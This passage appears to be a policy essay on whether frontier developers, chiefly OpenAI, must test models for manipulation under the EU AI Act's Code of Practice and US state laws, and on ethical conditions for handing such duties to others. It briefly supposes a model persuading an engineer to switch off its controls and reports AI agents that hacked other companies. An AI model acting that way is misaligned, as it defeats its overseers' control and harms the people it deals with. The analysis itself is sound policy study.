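- A developer need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment of the same model that are still appropriate.
- It may do without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
- It may also do without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

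A weakness of the last exception is that a developer could compare a new model with one that nobody had fully assessed for manipulation. Any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the safe point of comparison, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. But the new model must score no higher on tests of general ability, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk, so a developer could hardly use this exception for a more capable flagship. The developer must also run at least a light test of the ability in question.

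The developer must complete the whole process before it places the model on the market. It must then send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include all the relevant test results and at least five random examples from each test.

### Whether OpenAI's framework satisfies the Code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework differs from the Code's requirements on manipulation in several places.

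| Required for each specified risk | What OpenAI's public framework has for manipulation |
|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | A general statement that it develops scenarios for systemic risks |
| Model evaluations | A view that many of these risks are better addressed by monitoring than by evaluations before release |
| Estimate of probability and severity | None yet |
| Monitoring after release | Yes |
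| Capability tiers | None yet |

The clearest conflict is over Measure 4.1's requirement that a signatory define measurable levels of capability, or tiers, for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk, but only where "the systemic risk is not a specified systemic risk". Manipulation is a specified risk, so OpenAI cannot use this alternative.

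The subject is new, but that does not fully explain why OpenAI has not published tiers for manipulation. OpenAI also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and it published three of those anyway. It could have done the same for manipulation and revised the tiers later.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which lists monitoring as a fifth element in addition to evaluation. A signatory may release a model only after judging the risk acceptable, and monitoring cannot inform that judgment when nobody outside the company has used the model. OpenAI could draw on its monitoring of earlier models, but the new model may be more persuasive than they were.

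One could still argue that OpenAI complies, because the public document is only a summary. The Code lets a company remove material from the public version to protect its safeguards or commercial secrets, so the unredacted framework that the AI Office receives might contain a provisional tier. However, OpenAI's statement that it is still developing an approach reads as a description of its actual practice, not as the result of a redaction.

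A defender could also point out that OpenAI prefers monitoring only for "many" manipulation risks, which leaves room to evaluate the others before release. Measure 3.2 also allows a developer to test propensities instead of persuasive power, so OpenAI's tests for flattery and emotional reliance might count. But those tests examine how a model treats its own user, which is different from the organised campaigns that the framework mainly describes as manipulation.

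The best argument for OpenAI comes from the Code's recitals, the introductory principles that guide how to read it. One recital recognises developers that achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, but requires them to demonstrate the result. OpenAI could claim to meet the Code's purpose if it showed that its investigators stop influence operations at least as well as testing models beforehand would. Its October 2026 report on Russian and Iranian campaigns would be some evidence, although both campaigns had reached the public before OpenAI exposed them. But another recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, which favours more assessment of manipulation.

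Judging by the published text, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code, most clearly on tiers and risk estimates. The AI Office could know of something in the full framework that changes this conclusion. OpenAI has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and to writing a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the Code.

A company that falls short of the Code does not automatically break the law, because it can comply with the Act in other ways. If OpenAI fell short, it would have to show that it had assessed manipulation adequately by another method, and it would lose much of the legal certainty that signing the Code was meant to bring.

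Regulators and companies are still working out how to apply these duties. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, tries to make their use of the Code consistent. It discussed scenarios for harmful manipulation in March 2026, and in July the Commission held a session on monitoring after release. The March discussion gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that the field is immature, because a developer needs agreed scenarios before it can design a good test. It also suggests that the Commission expects signatories to do the work now.

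### Why manipulation stayed on the list when discrimination did not

Early drafts of the Code also required developers to assess large-scale illegal discrimination. Civil society groups objected when the third draft, in March 2025, moved this and other risks to fundamental rights onto a list that developers could choose to consider.

One argument for the change was that downstream companies, which build products on someone else's model, were better placed to deal with such risks. Suppose a recruitment firm uses a model to rank job applicants. Unlike the developer, the firm knows which jobs it is filling, what information the model receives and who gets an interview, so it can check whether the model ranks women below equally qualified men.

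But if the bias comes from the model's training, every recruitment firm that uses the model may have the same problem, and each would have to discover it separately. Small firms may lack the skill or access to do so. The developer could look for the bias once and correct it for all of them.

The final Code is a compromise. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights, such as those involving discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, but unlike with the four specified risks, they can conclude that a particular risk is not systemic for their model. The definition of manipulation also addresses some of these risks, since it mentions harm to fundamental rights and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics, such as religion or disability.

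The argument about downstream companies closely resembles OpenAI's claim that others must solve much of the persuasion problem. The drafters relaxed the duty for discrimination but kept manipulation on the required list. This makes it harder to argue that the Code implicitly exempts manipulation on the grounds that others are better placed to handle it.

A relevant difference between the two risks is whether a downstream company is involved. A recruitment firm has its own legal duties and can test its product before using it. When a person talks directly to ChatGPT, OpenAI provides both the model and the product, with no company in between.

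### Developers that have not signed

A company such as Meta can decline to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and still sell its models in Europe, but it must show by other means that it complies with Article 55 of the AI Act. Because it is not bound by the code's list of four systemic risks, it could argue that manipulation is not a systemic risk.

Its strongest argument would be that the Act covers only risks "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. In experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o, which suggests that persuasion may not be specific to the frontier. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter have urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

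The Commission could answer that the best recent models have out-argued champion debaters, and that a small model cannot hold long, tailored conversations with millions of people. It also appears to read the Act broadly. When it announced the start of enforcement, it said that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It did not limit this to companies that had signed the Code, so a non-signatory that ignored manipulation would take a considerable legal risk.

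The Act also prohibits some manipulative AI systems, whoever makes them. The prohibition concerns what a system does to people and does not prescribe a test, but a company that has never checked its system for manipulation may not know that it is selling a prohibited product.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

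The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the subjects to Euractiv but did not mention manipulation. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the subjects she described included protection against model theft, the access developers give to outside evaluators, and how developers monitor use after release.

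The questions on monitoring could still matter, because poor answers would weaken OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring instead of prior tests. A company that ignores a formal request can eventually be fined for that alone.

The most serious action reported so far concerns cybersecurity, not a missing manipulation test. In October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, although lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal probes that month.

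Limited staff may be a reason to expect slow progress on manipulation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The drafters of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. A hacked company can show investigators its logs, but the AI Office would need experts and probably volunteers to establish that an untested model was dangerously manipulative. It could much more easily show that a developer had no tiers or risk estimate, by reading the developer's documents.

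### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

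The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it meets two conditions. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
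- evade the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation is not on this list, and the second condition excludes most cases of it, however harmful. Even an anti-vaccine campaign that led to thousands of deaths would not count, because people would have run the campaign and the model would only have written their arguments. A manipulated election would also fall outside the law, even if the law did not require deaths or financial loss.

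Some manipulation could still qualify as part of another act, such as theft, which the law defines to include theft by false pretences. If an AI agent, acting without supervision, impersonated a bank's executives and tricked its staff into transferring more than $1 billion, that would meet both conditions. A model that persuaded an engineer to switch off its controls could count as evading its developer if the loss was large enough. A careful developer would therefore have some reason to test for social engineering and deception, as OpenAI already does under other headings.

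Even for the risks it covers, the California law does not prescribe particular tests. Developers must explain how they set and assess their own thresholds, and the state can then hold them to that explanation. This gives companies some reason to promise little. OpenAI's framework, which the company also uses to comply with the California law, names harmful manipulation although the state does not require it to. But OpenAI does not commit to testing for manipulation, so if it never ran such a test, it would not be breaking a promise the state could enforce.

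### New York and the White House accord

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law, including in its definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main differences concern enforcement. New York will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and will set up an office to oversee developers. Neither difference adds manipulation to the risks that developers must assess.

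At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps concern how a company organises its oversight but do not specify which risks it should test for.

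The coming standards could fill that gap by naming risk categories, or they could let each company choose its own. If the standards name manipulation, an auditor can ask to see the test for it. But if they only require a company to follow its own procedures, an auditor could approve a company whose procedures never mention manipulation.

American users may get some protection from the European rules. A developer that releases a model in both places on the same day has to finish its European assessment first, so any manipulation test it runs for the AI Office also comes before the American release. If it released the model in the United States first, it would not have to complete that assessment before Americans began using the model.

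## When responsibility for a risk can be passed to others

A developer can obey the law and still leave the public unprotected against manipulation, particularly in the United States, where laws on catastrophic AI risk exclude most manipulation. Some people think a developer is morally free to skip testing for manipulation because others must supply the remedies, while others think it must test regardless. A third view is that a developer may leave a risk out under certain conditions, chiefly that somebody else has actually taken responsibility for it.

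A developer's responsibility for a risk may include at least three duties: to find out what its model can do, to disclose what it finds, and to remedy the danger. An argument for passing one of these duties to others may fail for the other two. OpenAI's appeal to society in 2025 concerned remedies, but by removing the persuasion category, OpenAI also ended its commitment to measure persuasion and publish the result.

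### When many people contribute to one harm

Suppose a chatbot persuades an elderly man to give his savings to a swindler. One company trained the model, another used it to build the chatbot, the swindler wrote the chatbot's instructions, a platform ran the advertisement that led the man to it, and a bank transferred the money. Each of them can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others.

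The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He judged each official separately instead of blaming whoever is at the top, as is common, or the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual escape. He considered whether the official's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if the official was at fault for not knowing. On this view, a developer that chose not to test for manipulation could not excuse itself by pleading ignorance of how manipulative its model was, unless it had a good reason for not testing.

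Thompson also gave little weight to the excuse that someone else would have done the same anyway. AI companies use a version of this excuse. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add beyond competitors' models. This comparison can be sensible, because withholding something that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But if each of the six compares itself with the other five, all six can relax their standards together without any appearing to add to the risk.

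Anthropic gave a related argument for rewriting its policy in February 2026. GovAI explains that the company's main justification was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. This is a fair point about reducing the risk, since one careful company cannot protect the public from careless ones. It is a weaker reason to skip testing, because a developer can learn what its own model does whether or not its rivals test theirs.

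Iris Marion Young, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), considered harms that arise even though most of those involved follow accepted rules. One of her examples is clothing from sweatshops, which passes through a long chain of factories, agents and shops. Young argued that everyone who takes part in such a system shares a responsibility to change it. She distinguished this from blame for past wrongs, and thought people could fulfil it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the system, what they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others.

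OpenAI's remark about systemic and societal solutions sounds much like Young's view of responsibility. But for her, sharing a responsibility releases no one from it, and a company that controls a technology and profits from it must do more than a teacher who warns pupils about chatbots. Her account is less useful for deciding exactly what the company should do, because funding research or lobbying for a new law might satisfy it as well as a test would.

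### Who is best placed to act

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On his view, the law should generally place the cost of an accident, regardless of blame, on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

This principle supports part of OpenAI's position. A social media platform can remove a network of fake accounts much more cheaply than a developer can make a model useless to propagandists. But if the danger is a chatbot's influence on its own users, the developer is probably the cheapest cost avoider, because nobody else can easily change the model.

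Calabresi refined the idea with Jon Hirschoff in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and then act on the answer. A platform may have the best tools for dealing with propaganda but be unable to make that comparison if it doesn't know what a new model can do.

Suppose, for example, that a platform would have to spend $2 million to defend against every kind of manipulation a new model might make easier. If the developer spent $200,000 on a test and told the platform which kind to expect, the platform could get the same protection for $1 million, and the total cost would fall to $1.2 million. The platform would still be the right party to supply the remedy, but the cheapest arrangement would include the developer's test.

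If the platform learned nothing useful from the test, the test would only add $200,000 to the total cost. Calabresi's approach therefore doesn't show that developers must always test.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that we have a special responsibility to protect people whose interests depend heavily on our choices, even if we have made no promise or contract. He argued that this responsibility grows with our power to affect them. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening depends on the developer's decisions about its memory, its tone and how readily it disagrees. A newspaper reader who comes across a planted article depends much less on the developer and much more on the editor.

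Goodin accepted that people can meet a responsibility through others, but wrote in his article *Responsibilities* (1986) that they must still satisfy themselves that some process will bring about the result, check from time to time that it is working, and change or replace it if it stops. A parent who hires a babysitter, for example, must still choose someone suitable and come home if the babysitter falls ill.

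### What a company owes whatever governments do

Under the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company's duty does not shrink when a government takes up the problem or neglects it. According to the commentary, a company's responsibility to respect human rights "exists independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations. The Principles are not a treaty and do not mention AI models, but manipulation can affect rights they cover, including the right to hold opinions without interference.

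They also treat the three duties differently. A company should assess the harm it might do, and the commentary lists a product launch among the occasions for an assessment. It should be ready to communicate how it deals with the harm, particularly when affected people raise concerns. It should provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, if it caused or contributed to the harm. If the harm is only linked to its products through someone else's conduct, it need not provide the remedy itself, but it should still try to prevent or reduce the harm.

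One passage comes close to OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category. Principle 24 lets a company that cannot deal with every harm at once begin with those that are most severe, or that would become irremediable if it waited. This supports OpenAI's decision to reserve its strictest safeguards for a few dangers. But the passage mainly concerns the order in which a company acts on harms, and it assumes that the company has some idea of what they are. (A company with too many suppliers or customers to examine may also start its assessments where the risk looks greatest, so the Principles do not require equal study of everything.)

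American product law reaches a similar result in a different way. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who became ill after decades of exposure to asbestos. The court held that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their products and must test them, more thoroughly when the danger is greater. It added that a manufacturer may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry" about its product.

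The law lets manufacturers pass on part of the duty to warn. A company that makes a prescription drug can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can explain the risk. Courts have made an exception for some mass vaccination programmes, in which no doctor considered each patient individually, and required the manufacturer to make sure the warning reached the patients. California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to raw asbestos in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). A supplier could rely on the buyer to warn others if that reliance was reasonable and the buyer had received an adequate warning or already understood the danger.

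These cases concern physical injury, and a model is harder to test than a sheet of insulation because its behaviour changes with every conversation. They are still useful examples of courts allowing a company to pass responsibility for a risk to someone else. A doctor can take over the duty to warn patients only because the drug company has studied the drug and passed on what it learned.

### Which of the three duties can move

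A government institute, a university or a contractor can test a model for dangerous capabilities in the developer's place. Before release, though, they depend on the developer for access, so the developer must at least arrange the tests.

Responsibility for disclosure is harder to pass on, because nobody else can reveal what only the developer knows. But the developer has some choice about whom to tell. A detailed account of which tactics work best on frightened or lonely people could help a swindler, so the developer might give the details to a regulator and publish only a summary. The regulator could then take over warning the public.

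Responsibility for remedies can be passed to others most freely, because platforms, banks, schools and courts can each do things that a developer cannot. The exception is a fault in the model or product. For example, if a chatbot keeps pressing users after they have said no, the company that runs it has to fix it.

### The danger of giving public duties to companies

Expecting companies to protect the public can also give them too much power. Milton Friedman made the classic version of this objection in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that an executive who spends shareholders' money on a social goal is levying a tax and deciding how to spend it. In his view, these are government functions, and whoever performs them should be elected.

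John Ruggie, who later wrote the UN Guiding Principles, raised a related worry in 2006 when he criticised an earlier UN draft that would have given companies many of the same human rights duties as states. He wrote that companies are not democratic institutions, and that making them responsible for so much could weaken the pressure on governments to answer to their citizens. If voters came to expect OpenAI to protect their elections, they might demand less of their election authority.

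Both objections are much stronger against remedies, such as deciding which parties may use a model, than against measurement. A regulator would need test results to choose a limit on manipulation.

Testing carries some of this danger because a company that designs the test also decides what counts as manipulation, and an understaffed regulator may adopt the company's definition. Public bodies could reduce the problem by writing the definition themselves, as the EU already has in its Code of Practice.

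A developer can also overstep by declaring that society must solve a problem. That assigns work to legislatures, schools and platforms that may never have agreed to it and may have no money for it.

### Conditions for a legitimate handover

Together, these ideas suggest five conditions under which a developer could hand over a duty and leave a risk out of its own tests:

1. The developer names the recipient and the duty. This is an inference from Thompson's problem of many hands, because a duty that belongs to "society" belongs to nobody in particular whom the public can hold to account.
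2. The recipient is able to do the work. This comes from Calabresi and Hirschoff, who looked for the party that can both judge the danger and act on its judgment.
3. The recipient is willing, either because it has agreed or because it already has the duty by law. This is partly an inference. *Webb* requires reasonable reliance on the other party, and it is seldom reasonable to rely on someone who has not accepted the job.
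4. The developer gives the recipient the information it needs. The product cases support this directly for warnings, and extending it to other duties is an inference.
5. The developer checks by a fixed date whether the arrangement works, and takes the duty back if it does not. Goodin requires the checking and the replacement. The fixed date is an inference, since a promise to check "from time to time" is easy to put off.

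None of these writers proposed the whole list, and a reader who rejects one of the inferences could accept the rest.

These conditions are less demanding than they may look, because an arrangement can meet most of them without any paperwork. Carmakers rely on the police to catch drunk drivers without naming an officer or signing an agreement, since the police already have a legal duty to do so and the powers and information to carry it out. Carmakers still crash-test their cars, even though a drunk driver may cause the crash.

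More seriously, a developer could satisfy the conditions in form only. It might name a small charity that it funds, send the charity a summary and renew the arrangement every year. The second condition has to exclude this, because a recipient that cannot risk displeasing the developer cannot do the work, however skilled its staff.

The conditions also apply only to risks serious enough to create a duty. OpenAI could reply that persuasion falls below that level, so it has nothing to hand over. That position would be consistent, but it needs evidence that the risk is small, and it fits poorly with the company's statement that the risk needs solutions from society.

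### How SaferAI scores unexplained omissions

A developer that relies on either argument should at least publish its reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) includes this among the 65 criteria in SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies: "Exclusions are clearly justified and documented."

A company can meet the criterion by covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research, and by dividing loss of control into more specific risks. If it omits any of these, it must strongly justify each omission with research, published threat modelling or a review by named experts. It earns further credit for naming risks it might monitor later and stating precisely what would lead it to start monitoring them.

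Scores run from 0%, where the framework does not address the matter at all, to 100%. A score of 50% means the framework addresses it moderately well but with important gaps.

| Score for justifying omissions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |

OpenAI leads largely because most of the other developers explain almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues credit it with publishing its criteria for including a risk, but note that neither OpenAI nor Meta explains why the risks they left out fail those criteria. Cohere did explain why it rejected nuclear risk and autonomous replication, arguing that studies of these dangers lacked mature methods and clear threat models, but it still received only 10%.

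Google DeepMind's 10% score is puzzling, because Stelling and colleagues describe it as the only company to cover all four risks and praise it for breaking down loss of control. Together, these seem to satisfy the first way of meeting the criterion. They may have thought the breakdown too thin. Either way, the score is not a sign that Google DeepMind neglects manipulation.

These scores also depend on the raters' judgment. In SaferAI's earlier ratings from July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute published, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received 10% on this criterion, while Meta and xAI received 0%. OpenAI's score later rose to 50%, but its framework had not changed since April 2025, so the raters probably read it more generously the second time.

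The newer scores are also out of date, because they cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which has since been replaced. Anthropic has published the first Risk Report under the new policy, which concentrates on a few catastrophic risks and discusses why. More recent grades cover broader subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing OpenAI's wider range of evaluations and its work with outside testers.

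SaferAI gives the criterion only 5% of the weight in a company's total score, so OpenAI's 50% on it contributes 2.5 points to an overall score of 33%. A company could also earn full marks for a well-researched explanation of why it omitted a risk even if nobody else was dealing with that risk, so the conditions for a handover need to be stricter than this criterion.

### Nuclear risk

OpenAI explained its decision to make nuclear and radiological risks a Research Category much more fully than its decision to drop persuasion. It said it could not fully study the nuclear danger outside a classified setting, because the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is secret.

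OpenAI was able to study part of the risk from radiological and nuclear weapons. When it tested its o1 model in 2024, it had nine specialists in these weapons question a version that had not learned to refuse. It also tested the model on unclassified but sensitive expert knowledge. A private company cannot easily judge whether correct answers to such questions would bring anyone closer to a bomb, because the information needed to check is secret.

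OpenAI therefore had a good reason to involve the government, and it kept several duties. It continues the research it promises for every Research Category, trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons, and tests whether they refuse.

The arrangement is still vague about who does what. If a model showed a relevant ability, OpenAI would consult "appropriate US government actors", but it names no agency. It also promises periodic reviews without giving a date. A year later, OpenAI repeated the explanation in its governance framework and again promised to consult national security bodies. The framework groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under three capability tiers, but the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats.

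Anthropic faced the same secrecy but still had the test done. Its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile. For a year, NNSA staff tried to draw dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear weapons into worrying and harmless ones.

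Because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas conversations about nuclear weapons are rare in ordinary use.

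Real conversations were harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. A second step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

Here the NNSA did much of the investigation, Anthropic gave it access to the model, and both worked on the remedy. The public learned how well the classifier performed but not what the NNSA had discovered about Claude's abilities. That limit on disclosure is reasonable for nuclear weapons, provided the agency that has the findings can act on them.

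Even this arrangement depended on politics. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*). The Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. The order was unrelated to how well the nuclear work was going. Because an able and willing recipient can suddenly become unavailable, a developer needs a plan for taking the duty back.

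### Manipulation

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation meets fewer of the conditions than either response to nuclear risk.

| Condition | OpenAI on nuclear risk | Anthropic on nuclear risk | OpenAI on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The US government, but no particular agency | The NNSA | None for the risk as a whole |
| Able | Yes | Yes | Platforms for fake accounts; no clear recipient for private conversations |
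| Willing | Not stated | Yes in 2025; in doubt since February 2026 | No published agreement |
| Given the information | Consultation if a model shows the ability | Access to the model in a secure setting | Reports on misuse, but no promised test results |
| Date for review | Periodic, with no date | None published | Only the yearly review of the whole governance framework |

Responsibility is easier to pass on for the organised campaigns that OpenAI worries about most. OpenAI investigates these campaigns itself, so it leaves only part of the remedy to platforms, which can already remove fake accounts. If OpenAI and the platforms agreed more clearly on what information to share, OpenAI could probably meet the conditions for handing that part over.

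Nobody else has taken over the duty to find out how a chatbot influences its own users. The labelling efforts that OpenAI cited in 2025 do not examine conversations. OpenAI has kept part of this duty, since its tests for flattery and emotional reliance cover some of the danger, but it does not present them as tests for manipulation.

The nuclear case also makes it harder to defend leaving out manipulation. OpenAI involved the government in nuclear risk because the government has secrets that a company needs to judge the danger. With manipulation, the developer holds most of the information that outsiders lack. Google DeepMind ran its manipulation experiments with ordinary volunteers and no classified information.

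OpenAI could still hand over manipulation testing properly. If the UK's AI Security Institute took it on, for example, the two could sign an agreement requiring the institute to publish a summary when each model came out. They would also agree on who warns the public if the result is bad, and OpenAI would promise to run the test itself if the institute lacked the staff or lost its funding. OpenAI could then leave manipulation out of its own evaluations, and the public would still be informed.

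The company could also use the yearly review of its governance framework, due by January 2027, to state which duties it is keeping, who has accepted the others, and what evidence would lead it to test for manipulation again.
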